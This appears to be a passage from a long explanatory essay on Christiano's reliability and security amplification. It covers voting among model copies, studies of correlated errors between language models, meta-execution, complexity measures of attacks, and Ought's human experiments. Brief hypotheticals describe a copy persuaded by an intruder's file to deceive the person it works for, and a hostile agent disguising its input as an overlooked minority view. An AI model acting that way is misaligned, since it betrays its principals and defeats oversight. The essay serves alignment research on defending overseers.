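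Say that one step of capability amplification adds an amount of ability Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′. One step of reliability amplification divides the error rate by R and costs an amount of ability Δ. Undoing the damage from one capability step takes log(R′)/log(R) reliability steps, and their total cost has to be less than Δ′. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log(R′) > Δ/log(R)

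Capability amplification must add more ability per unit of reliability lost than reliability amplification sacrifices to restore that unit. If ten calls multiply the error by 10 and a vote divides it by 5, the overseer needs an average of about 1.43 votes per capability step. If that step adds two units of ability, each vote must reduce ability by less than about 1.4 units.

The condition is easier to meet when voting reduces the error to 3ε², because squaring a tiny number makes it far smaller. Suppose a vote reduces ability so much that restoring it takes three rounds of ten calls. Those rounds multiply the error by about 1,000, and the vote then turns 1,000ε into 3,000,000ε². The final error is lower than the original ε if ε is below about one in three million. Christiano's person who fails one day in a million has an error rate about three times too high. He considered the general condition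 plausible but far from certain, and thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### Questions that most copies get wrong

A reader of the 2019 reprint objected that voting amplifies any error that most copies make, so a 70% failure rate, for example, becomes 78% when three copies vote. The reader asked whether the scheme assumed that agents have only a small chance of failing on any given input.

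Christiano agreed, and left security amplification to handle inputs that reliably cause failure. This is consistent with his definition of a good agent, but it means voting depends on another method to deal with every question that most copies get wrong.

The reader also asked where a purely random failure would come from. When a model does something harmful, it is usually responding to some input. If the early agents handle only questions too simple to corrupt them, it is hard to see why they would fail at all.

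Errors may come from randomness in how a model writes its answers. In that case, three calls to one model are three separate draws, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Errors may also come from training. A training run might, by bad luck, produce a model that is hostile in some hidden way. Every copy of that model would also be hostile, so a vote among copies would be unanimous and wrong. To guard against this, the three agents would have to come from separate training runs that go wrong independently.

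### Errors in long tasks

Language models now carry out tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, so researchers can compare the simple arithmetic with the models' actual performance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same calculation. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. The longest task it can finish half the time is therefore ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. A small improvement in accuracy lengthens that task greatly, from 69 steps at 99% accuracy to 693 at 99.9%.

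Their experiment removed everything difficult except the length. Each model received a dictionary that gave a whole number for each of a hundred common words. On every turn it saw one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested without step-by-step reasoning, had the correct total less than half the time.

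Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more of them. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models trained to reason before answering were not. Accuracy also improved when the researchers hid earlier turns from the model.

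The result is fairly good news for amplification, where each copy starts with a fresh question and does not see a long record of earlier mistakes. But a wrong answer can still do damage, because the copy above treats it as a fact. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes this in agents that work with databases and code, where a missing filter or a wrong identifier near the start passes from step to step until the final result is internally consistent but completely wrong.

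*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures this in software engineering, computer use and scientific work. In runs of 20 to 200 steps, one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Clustering within a run makes the simple formula too pessimistic, provided that the average error rate already includes the inherited errors. For example, a tree of 10,000 calls with an average error rate of 0.01% contains one error on average. If errors were independent, about 63% of such trees would contain at least one, but if errors always came in groups of ten, only about 10% would. Voting fails under a different kind of clustering, where several voters make the same mistake on the same question.

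The number of steps is also a crude guide to how many chances there are to do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, when it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Voting on those two actions would have taken much less computation than voting on all 98, although a vote at the end would still rely on any earlier mistakes.

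### A million steps, and a puzzle with fewer than two hundred

The best evidence for voting comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

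The system used each call for a single move and gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. Several calls voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

If a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer will be the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). If calls are right 99% of the time, the whole puzzle would still fail about 66% of the time with a required lead of three votes, but only about 1% of the time with a lead of four. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. This supports Christiano's hope that redundancy can control error in a long process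 made of unreliable parts.

The result also depended on errors being close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Without the rule for discarding suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

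This happened when *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two rows of coloured pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping along a line. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini handled most moves easily, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side, but with 12 the success rate with voting was only 16%.

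More votes could not have corrected those moves. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong answer about 93% of the time. This is a harmless case of the reader's objection to Christiano, since nobody had designed those positions to confuse the model. Ordinary tasks can contain inputs on which the copies reliably fail, and a designer may not know in advance which ones.

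Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy. When the first votes disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system took its votes from these overlapping predictions. A move that was hard to predict first was often easier when the model reached it from an earlier position. The success rate rose to 56% with 12 pieces and reached 76% with 13, but with 12 pieces the method used more than four times as much text as plain voting. It also can't correct an error when the first votes all agree on the same wrong move, because the extra predictions are made only after a disagreement.

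The hard moves differed from model to model, so a group of different models might have avoided some of them. Using different models instead of copies of one model is the obvious way to make errors more independent, and several teams have measured how well it works.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a third, because each question had three wrong options. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate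 models from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the paper's measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers compared models only with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the remaining similarity rose with ability. If this continues, the models people most want as overseers will be the least able to catch each other's mistakes.

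Voting helps less when the voters' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent votes equivalent to *k* voters with correlation ρ. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

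The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

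Other subjects give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions about share prices, and their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the voters had been independent.

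These figures allow a rough check on Christiano's arithmetic. *Unanimously Bullish* includes a simple model of correlated voters, in which a hidden factor makes all of them more or less likely to be right on a given question. The next table applies this model to three agents that each fail 1% of the time, then to ten calls that are each protected by such a vote.

| Correlation between agents' failures | Failure rate after one vote | Failure rate of ten protected calls |
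|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | 0.74% | 7.2% |

If agents fail independently, a round of amplification makes the system more reliable. A correlation of only 0.1 between their failures makes it less reliable instead, and the correlation Kohli measured removes most of the benefit of voting. Christiano's scheme can tolerate some correlation, but much less than current models show on these tasks.

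The comparison is limited because all these studies counted mistakes, such as a wrong legal option or a misread sentence. Christiano was worried about agents that stop being corrigible, which should be far rarer and may have other causes. A copy that turns hostile because of an unlucky random choice of words might do so independently of the other copies. Shared mistakes about Colombian law give some reason to doubt this, since they show how much models have in common, but they do not settle the question. To test it directly with an agent that fails once in a million calls, a researcher would need about 30 million calls to collect 30 failures, and would then have to put the same questions to other copies and recognise any harm in their answers.

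### When many answers are right

The tests so far had answers that a computer could compare. Most questions worth asking an amplified system do not have such answers, and there is much less evidence on whether voting works for them.

Open-ended work can help a vote in one respect. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that there are many ways to get a long derivation wrong, so wrong answers tend to scatter while right ones agree. A right answer with 40% of the votes can win easily if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. But this requires a single right answer. In Christiano's example with 99 good answers, the good answers scatter, and a small group of copies with the same bad idea could outvote each of them.

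Approval voting is supposed to solve this, so it matters whether agents can recognise good work they did not produce. Meyerson and colleagues report an encouraging early test in which a system had to multiply large numbers without being given a strategy. Some agents proposed ways of splitting the problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This test is closer to Christiano's scheme than the Tower of Hanoi test, because the agents had to judge each other's plans. Still, anyone can check the answer to a multiplication, and Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks that need real insight for future work.

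Judging goes worse when the work is less definite. In one of Kohli's tests, the nine models picked the better of two responses, which is almost exactly what an agent does in an approval vote. Their nine votes were again worth only two independent ones. Kohli also cites a 2025 finding by Jiang and colleagues that different models write strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Such similarity would make it easier for copies to agree, which would remove one of Christiano's worries, but agreement between copies that would agree anyway is little evidence that an answer is good.

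Christiano wanted the agents to talk before they vote. This can help, because an agent that has found the right argument can explain it to the others, who may be able to check it more easily than they could have found it. But *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a proof by Estornell and Liu that the majority in a debate can lock in a wrong answer when the models' errors are highly correlated. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of how errors shrink in networks of agents and cites the million-step result as evidence for it, but the theory excludes debate. It assumes that a check is either sound or missing, whereas an agent in a debate can be persuasive and wrong.

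Agents solving the Tower of Hanoi also don't need private plans. The next agent needs only the position of the disks, the last move and the fixed strategy, so any agent can take over at any point. Sinha and colleagues note that real tasks may allow several correct plans, and that a model can depart from the plan it was given without making a mistake. This would be true of three agents repairing a network, and the million-step result provides little evidence about whether they could agree on a shared plan that remains usable if the agent that wrote it fails.

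Some developers have one agent merge the candidates instead of choosing a single winner. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for such an agent not to ignore minority views, because one candidate that covers an important point well can be worth more than many that omit it. This is sensible advice for writing a research report, where the usual fault is leaving something out. But it is dangerous when one of the agents writing the candidates is hostile, because that agent's contribution is also a minority view, and the agent will have tried to make it look like the important point that the others missed.

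## How was security amplification meant to protect the overseer?

Voting can't help with a question that makes every copy fail, so Christiano proposed changing what the copies see. If a question would corrupt anyone who reads it, many copies can each read a fragment of it. Together they can work out what the question means and answer it, though none of them has read it in full.

### What Christiano meant by security

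The designers start with an agent, A, that answers in about a second. They may use many calls to A over a day to build a slower system, A⁺, that is significantly more secure. Security here means how hard it is to find an input on which the agent "behaves badly". Christiano admitted that this phrase is slippery, and took it to mean roughly that the agent doesn't do even approximately what people want.

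Attacks can be difficult in different ways, since one may need a lot of computation and another detailed knowledge of the overseer. Christiano therefore required only that A⁺ be much harder to attack by some sensible measure. In *Universality and security amplification*, he later tried out a measure based on how complex a question is.

Christiano insisted that each round of amplification multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find an input that corrupts the human. If each round adds a day, the attacker needs eleven days after ten rounds. If each round doubles the time, the attacker needs 1,024 days after ten rounds and about three million years after thirty.

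Security amplification has to start with a human who is already fairly secure. If ordinary inputs often made the human fail, dividing the question would only produce more inputs for the human to fail on. Christiano thought people were secure enough to begin with because other people can't reliably exploit them. Con artists fool some of their targets, but they can't count on fooling any particular careful person.

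Security amplification is only meant to remove weaknesses, so the models trained during the process don't have to become smarter. Christiano mainly wanted to use the resulting agent as a judge, because a weak agent that is very hard to fool could safely score the results of an enormous search.

Security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the human. Training can add others, such as when the model fails on an altered input that would not have fooled the person it imitates. Some models may also be unable to represent secure behaviour.

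The method also does not protect an overseer from the model they are training. Each round ends with distillation, which already requires an overseer who can judge that model's output.

Christiano also required the method to work without anyone discovering what the weakness is, which makes the problem much harder. A sufficiently capable system might eventually find the argument that would corrupt it and take precautions, but a weak agent needs protection before then. The designers can't supply a list of dangerous inputs, because they have the same blind spots as the overseer and the attacker may be smarter than they are.

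### How meta-execution works

Normally an agent reads a question and decides what to do. In meta-execution, copies of the agent make that decision through a long procedure in which each copy answers some version of "what should happen next?"

The copies work with messages, which contain text and pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for another message or another copy, and its content stays hidden until a copy opens it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this with multiplication. A copy sees the question "What is #1 * #2?" without seeing either number. It can open #2 and read "5019", or it can leave both pointers closed and ask another copy whether #1 equals 1. A copy can also summarise a book by opening one sentence at a time, each with a pointer to the rest of the book.

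A copy can do only four things:

- open a pointer
- create a new copy
- send a message to a copy and see the reply
- finish by replying to whoever asked the question

Because messages can contain closed pointers, a copy can ask for "the list #3" to be sorted without seeing anything on the list. The reply is a pointer to a new, sorted list, and #3 still points to the old one. Answering a question doesn't change a copy either. The system creates a new version that remembers the exchange and keeps the earlier version without that memory. Christiano chose this design so that each copy's only job is to send back a helpful reply. If copies could edit shared documents, each would need to know how all the others were using those documents.

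Christiano also described a version in which the system might start with a budget of a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that asks a question passes on part of its budget with the question. When a copy's budget runs out, it has to reply at once, though it may reply that it needs more and explain why.

The final answer is another message containing pointers, so the system has to read it out without showing all of it to anyone. It asks for the first character of the answer, then for everything after the first character, and repeats. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numerical code, and to identify that number, it asks whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. The whole process can be reduced to yes-or-no questions, and the system asks again if it gets any other reply.

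Pointers alone hide only details. The copy that sees "What is #1 * #2?" still reads a question that somebody else wrote. Meta-execution hides the question too. The copy at the top sees something like "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving #2?", and the wording of the real question is somewhere behind #2. Ought explains that wherever an ordinary tree would show a question to a person, meta-execution starts another tree to work out what that person should do with it. In an online comment, Liam Donovan asked whether the ordinary tree mainly supplies the ability and the extra layer mainly the security. That is a reasonable first description, since without the extra layer some copy would have to read the question as the attacker wrote it.

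### A sentence that nobody reads

The first weakness Christiano considered was an agent that fails whenever it sees a magic phrase, in his example "not playing solitaire". Suppose an office's front desk sends the system the message "The guard is not playing solitaire", and the system has to decide whether this is an emergency. It might proceed as follows, with a different copy of the agent handling each step.

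| What the copy sees | What the copy does |
|---|---|
| "What should an agent do after receiving #1?" | Asks what kind of thing #1 is |
| "A sentence made up of the words in list #2" | Hands each word to a separate copy and asks what the word contributes |
| One word, such as "not" or "solitaire" | Replies that the word denies something, or that it names a pastime |
| The replies about the words, with a pointer to each word | Builds a new message, "the claim that #3 lacks the property #4", where #4 means "is busy with #5" |
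| "The claim that #3 lacks the property #4" | Asks whether anybody's safety depends on #4 |
| "Does anybody's safety depend on someone being busy with #5?" | Opens #5, reads "solitaire" and replies "no" |

The top copy learns that there is no emergency. One copy read "not" and another read "solitaire", but no one saw the complete phrase. Ought's version of the procedure also divides the words into letters.

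This is a lot of work for six words and would seem hopeless for a thousand-word letter, so Christiano proposed spreading the work over several rounds of amplification. In one round, the group divides the letter into sentences and gives whole sentences to its members. Those members are models trained on a group that divided sentences into words. The system can take the most care with the smallest tasks.

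The copies still have to describe things to each other, and their descriptions could reproduce the phrase. A copy might summarise the message as "somebody is not playing solitaire" and send the summary to another copy, which then fails. Christiano also considered a harder case in which merely thinking of the phrase is enough to cause failure, so a copy that has read "not playing so" might fail if it starts guessing how the sentence ends.

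Christiano's main hope was that the copies could choose their words at random. What a copy reads depends partly on the outside input, which the attacker controls, and partly on how other copies describe that input. If they vary their descriptions, an attacker can't easily force them to produce a particular unusual phrase. The attacker would have to invent a situation that people tend to describe in exactly those words, even when they are trying to be unpredictable, rather than just write the phrase in a letter.

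Long inputs weaken this defence. Suppose there are twenty natural ways to express the dangerous idea, and copies choose among them at random. Any one summary then has a 5% chance of containing the phrase. If the attacker's letter repeats the idea so often that the copies write 100 summaries of it, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is over 99%. Christiano meant reliability amplification to handle accidents of this kind. Under his best-case assumptions, a vote among three copies at every summary would reduce the 99% to about 52%, and a second layer of voting would reduce it to less than 2%. The two remedies can therefore work together here, though two layers of voting take nine times as much computation.

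Randomising can't help if the phrase that triggers the failure is very common. Christiano said that if an agent fails whenever it sees "one more", it wasn't secure enough to start with. Randomising also can't help if the idea is dangerous, rather than its wording, since every faithful summary has to convey the idea.

### Arguments that convince for bad reasons

An argument can be dangerous however it is worded. Christiano assumed that hearing other people's arguments usually makes the agent's beliefs more accurate. The concern is that some arguments from a much more capable source might persuade the agent of almost anything. At some point the system has to decide whether such an argument is sound.

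Christiano hoped that the copies could make this decision indirectly. A person ordinarily reads two premises and a conclusion and feels that the conclusion follows. In meta-execution, a copy would instead receive the question "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" and would have to choose a method for answering it before opening any of the numbered items. Christiano believed that people can find methods at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and that they would trust the results more. He considered this largely an empirical question.

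He explained why more abstraction should mean more security by describing what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. If someone tells you that tomorrow you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe that your company's servers are at risk, you might as well believe that today. But if you learn exactly how the argument will persuade you and feel that it shouldn't, the evaluation must be faulty.

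An overseer can apply this test by reading a record of the reasoning instead of the argument itself. The intruder's file that convinced the copy that the company deserved to lose its data may be overwhelming to read. But the record might show only that the copy took a document from an unknown sender, accepted its accusations without checking them, and then decided to deceive the person it was working for. Someone who reads only the record can see that this is a bad way to reach a decision.

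Christiano saw two possible explanations for cases where the record is also convincing but the conclusion is wrong. One is that a step is faulty. For example, a copy might ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises and get an emphatic yes because something in that step is unreasonably persuasive. Another round of amplification could break that step into parts and examine it in the same way, much as it divides a sentence into words. The other possibility is that every step looks fine but the record as a whole has misled its reader.

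This second possibility could defeat the whole method. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the overseer, and whose record also convinces them, as does the record of how they judged that record, and so on without end. Such an argument would be a fixed point, which is something an operation leaves unchanged, because no amount of abstraction would change the verdict. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 days to find one, and security starts at one day and doubles with each round. Progress would stop after about ten rounds, because an attacker could always spend the 1,000 days and succeed, however many more rounds the designers ran.

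Christiano was not sure that such an argument should count as an attack, and he found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also pointed out that if an argument keeps convincing you as you examine your own reasons for believing it, you seem to believe it for reasons you endorse. A correct mathematical proof would also keep convincing you at every level of examination, so this can't be a sign that something is wrong.

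Christiano may have given up on examples too soon. An overseer might think that a certain authority is never mistaken, and an attacker could get that authority to make a false claim. The recorded reason for believing the claim would be "I believed this because the authority said so", and the overseer would approve of it. The recorded reason for that approval would be the same, so the overseer would approve again. Members of a cult could pass the test in this way. Christiano could answer that a careful overseer has no such blind trust, which is probably true in the obvious cases. But a person can endorse bad reasons, and the test can't detect errors in the standards that the person uses to apply it.

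Christiano thought a more mundane failure was much more likely. People may be unable to evaluate serious arguments through pointers and records, in which case somebody would have to read the arguments directly.

### Intuitions that nobody can take apart

A judgment can't be divided into smaller ones indefinitely. A person can often answer a question within twenty seconds without being able to explain further how they did it. Christiano expected most of these answers to be right and a few to be badly wrong. For instance, someone who considers a thought experiment about torture inside a computer simulation might panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on one question that the person gets badly wrong.

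If the intuition can't be divided, the copies can still be careful about how they use it. Christiano suggested four precautions:

- They can ask the question in many randomly varied forms, so that the answer doesn't depend on one unlucky wording.
- Before asking, they can examine a description of the question for reasons to distrust people's reactions to it.
- They can put related questions and look at the pattern of the answers.
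- They can treat the reaction as evidence and not as a verdict.

The last of these probably matters most. A person who panics at the thought experiment may conclude that preventing such torture is more important than anything else. If the system adopts that conclusion, the attack succeeds. The system can instead record only that the scenario led this person to say so, treat that as evidence about both the scenario and the person, and weigh it against its other evidence.

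Varying the question has the same limitation as voting. It helps when an error depends on the details of the question, but an intuition that is wrong about the subject itself will be wrong in every version. If fifteen of twenty versions set off the same panic, the panic looks strongly confirmed. Deciding how much weight to give a reaction also relies on other intuitions, which an attacker could target. Christiano again replied that if an intuition survives all of these checks, it isn't clear why anyone should call it a weakness. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the designers could then stop worrying.

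### What happened when people tried it

Christiano called his discussion of these cases vague and intuitive. His largest doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all while the copies kept trying to help. He later concluded that it couldn't on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Even if meta-execution worked, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it improved security.

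He thought experiments could settle much of this quickly, because people can play the part of the copies without waiting for advanced AI. He proposed two tests. In one, people would evaluate arguments or make decisions in the abstract, and researchers would check whether they did at least as well as people who read everything directly. In the other, researchers would pick a simple idea and test whether people could handle inputs about it without ever encountering the idea itself, even when someone had written the inputs to force it on them.

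In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano added a more direct approach, searching for attacks on a person. Someone who writes a new question every thirty seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. He would have been surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he expected the overseer could learn to resist any it did find. A search by people would be a useful check against accidents and ordinary intruders, but it would reveal much less about an attacker far more capable than the people searching.

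His own trials of meta-execution were informal. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with it in dwimmer, a project that tried to use it to automate programming. The experience made him significantly more optimistic about his security claims, though he was unsure whether dwimmer was a practical way to automate programming in the near future. He gave no measurements, and he did the reasoning himself, using a method he had designed. As far as he reported, nobody was attacking it.

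Ought, which Christiano helped to fund, ran the closest thing to the tests he had proposed. Ought (2018) held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In all but one session, the groups answered reading questions from an American college entrance exam, and each person usually had about ninety seconds to work on one piece of a question. One person alone would need five to ten minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. The organisers concluded that limiting how much text people could see, for example to 400 characters, would work better than limiting their time. They thought dividing the work this way was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

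In a parallel experiment, people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They solved 4 of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so it is hard to know how much of the failure came from dividing the work.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments with the next design, which included an adversary. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and another judge, under the same limits, then decided which expert had answered each question honestly. Neither expert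 could misquote the review.

Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. The participants did not develop good general strategies by playing, and even skilled ones made careless mistakes, so the organisers began giving the same work to several people and taking a vote. The trees also became very large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached an answer.

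Ought (2020) then simplified the task and obtained quantitative results. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with a few smaller claims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine them. Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments across 49 arguments.

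Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the arguments step by step, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones under the most favourable settings. These settings gave great weight to the most sceptical judge of each step, which is sensible when arguments may be dishonest, but the researchers chose them after seeing the data. Under a less sceptical rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Arguments with intermediate claims did not do clearly better than arguments that went straight from the quotations to the main claim.

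One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", though the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, but no short quotation did, so the second expert had little to answer with. A dishonest expert could exploit this by supporting a false claim with accurate quotations.

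These results show that people can sometimes detect a bad argument when each sees only a small part of it. They don't show that this works better than reading the argument directly, the comparison Christiano wanted, because no group of judges read the complete arguments under otherwise equal conditions. The dishonest expert in the 2019 experiments was also only trying to get a judge to pick a wrong answer, a much smaller goal than turning the judge against the people they work for. Nobody seems to have published a version of Christiano's other test, in which a group has to deal with an idea that none of its members is allowed to encounter.

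## How simple must a question be to be safe?

However finely a system divides a question, some copy eventually has to read a piece of it. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* (2018) argues that reading the pieces can be safe if they are simple enough, because an attack on a careful person would have to be fairly complex.

Suppose we can measure the complexity of a question. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the level below which questions are too simple to divide further. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If it is, a group can keep dividing any question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece falls below kᴬ and is therefore too simple to be an attack. Corrupting the group then takes a more complex question than corrupting one person. Groups can in turn serve as the members of a larger group, which raises the threshold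 again. Eventually any remaining attack should be too complex for anyone to find.

Christiano listed five things that the argument needs:

- a procedure for dividing questions
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a reason to think that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to think that every question below k⁰ is safe
- a reason to think that a group is corrigible if all its members are

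Christiano's candidate for the procedure was meta-execution, because it divides a question without anyone reading the whole question. He considered the group's corrigibility an important open problem.

### Complexity as improbability

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how likely a well-meaning person would be to come up with it by chance. He imagines picking at random from all the strategies he could use to choose a random question, leaving out any that are actively evil. He might type a random string, start from an event in his life, or sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss a coin at each branch. Half the time, his strategy is to think of a random question and take one of the sub-questions that would come up in answering it.

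Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. An argument worded precisely enough to make someone sabotage their employer might have 60 bits. Producing it by accident would take about 10¹⁸ draws, so in practice somebody would have to search for it.

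The definition also covers a copy that varies its wording at random. If η(Q) is the probability that the copy asks Q, the complexity of its behaviour is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. Suppose a question has twenty possible wordings, each with a complexity of 30 bits. A copy that always uses the same wording scores 30 bits, while a copy that chooses evenly among the twenty scores about 25.7. The lower score reflects an attacker's weaker control over what the next copy reads. Christiano also suggested a smoothed version that ignores a small share of cases, so that a single rare wording can't determine the result.

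### When is a piece simpler than the whole?

Suppose every question has N sub-questions. Take one sub-question, Q′, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the parent questions that can lead to it. Half the time, µ draws a random question and then picks one of its sub-questions. It draws the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up the parents and halving the total gives a lower limit:

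µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Q′ is simpler than a particular parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The lower limit guarantees this when

µ(Q) / Σµ(Qᵢ) < 1 / 2N

The left-hand side is the chance of correctly guessing the parent Q from Q′ alone. With 16 sub-questions, this chance must be below 1/32. Since 32 is 2⁵, each sub-question must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent. This requirement grows slowly with the number of sub-questions, from about 2.6 bits for three to 11 bits for a thousand.

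Christiano's example of a suitable sub-question is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for some event. It could come from asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether the Spanish flu led to it. Suppose 100 parent questions could lead to this sub-question, each with 16 sub-questions and a complexity of 30 bits. The formula then guarantees that the sub-question has at most 28.4 bits. With only ten possible parents, the upper limit would be 31.7 bits, so the sub-question might be more complex than its parent.

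Each bit lost doubles the number of random draws needed to find a question. If every split removed at least 1.6 bits, each round of amplification would make the simplest attack about three times harder to find by chance, and ten rounds would make it nearly 90,000 times harder. Christiano wanted security amplification to multiply the difficulty in this way.

He thought the real situation was better than the formula implies, because people also think of simple questions without starting from a parent question. But the guarantee fails if an attacker chooses a question that can easily be guessed from any of its sub-questions. An example is a long argument, in a philosophical vocabulary the attacker has invented, that the overseer has a duty to leak a file. Any sub-question that uses this vocabulary must have come from that argument or a similar one.

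This may be why Christiano wanted the links between sub-questions and their parents to form a "small-set expander". In such a network, any small set of sub-questions leads back to a much larger set of possible parents, so an isolated cluster of strange questions can't exist. He did not show that meta-execution divides questions this way. He wrote of his measure that "there's no way that this is the right definition" and invited others to improve it. The formula shows what a proof might look like, but it does not establish that real questions become simpler when people divide them.

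### A hundred million test questions

To estimate kᴬ, Christiano imagined a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who had been warned about every known danger. He asked how many random questions testers would have to try before finding one that corrupted this person.

Ten testers who each checked about 200,000 questions a year would need fifty years to get through 100 million. Christiano expected that testers who put a little effort into looking for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. At that rate, the same ten people could do the equivalent work in between about three weeks and five years.

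He felt "pretty safe" relying on a set of 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he was not sure where in between attacks would begin to appear. The two figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. They are one person's intuitions, and they are 22 orders of magnitude apart.

### An overseer who could be a table

William Saunders realised in 2018 that these numbers imply a very different overseer from the one many readers had pictured. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day to work on an input and may read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a finite set, both in the original question and in replies from other copies, and has to pass everything else along unread.

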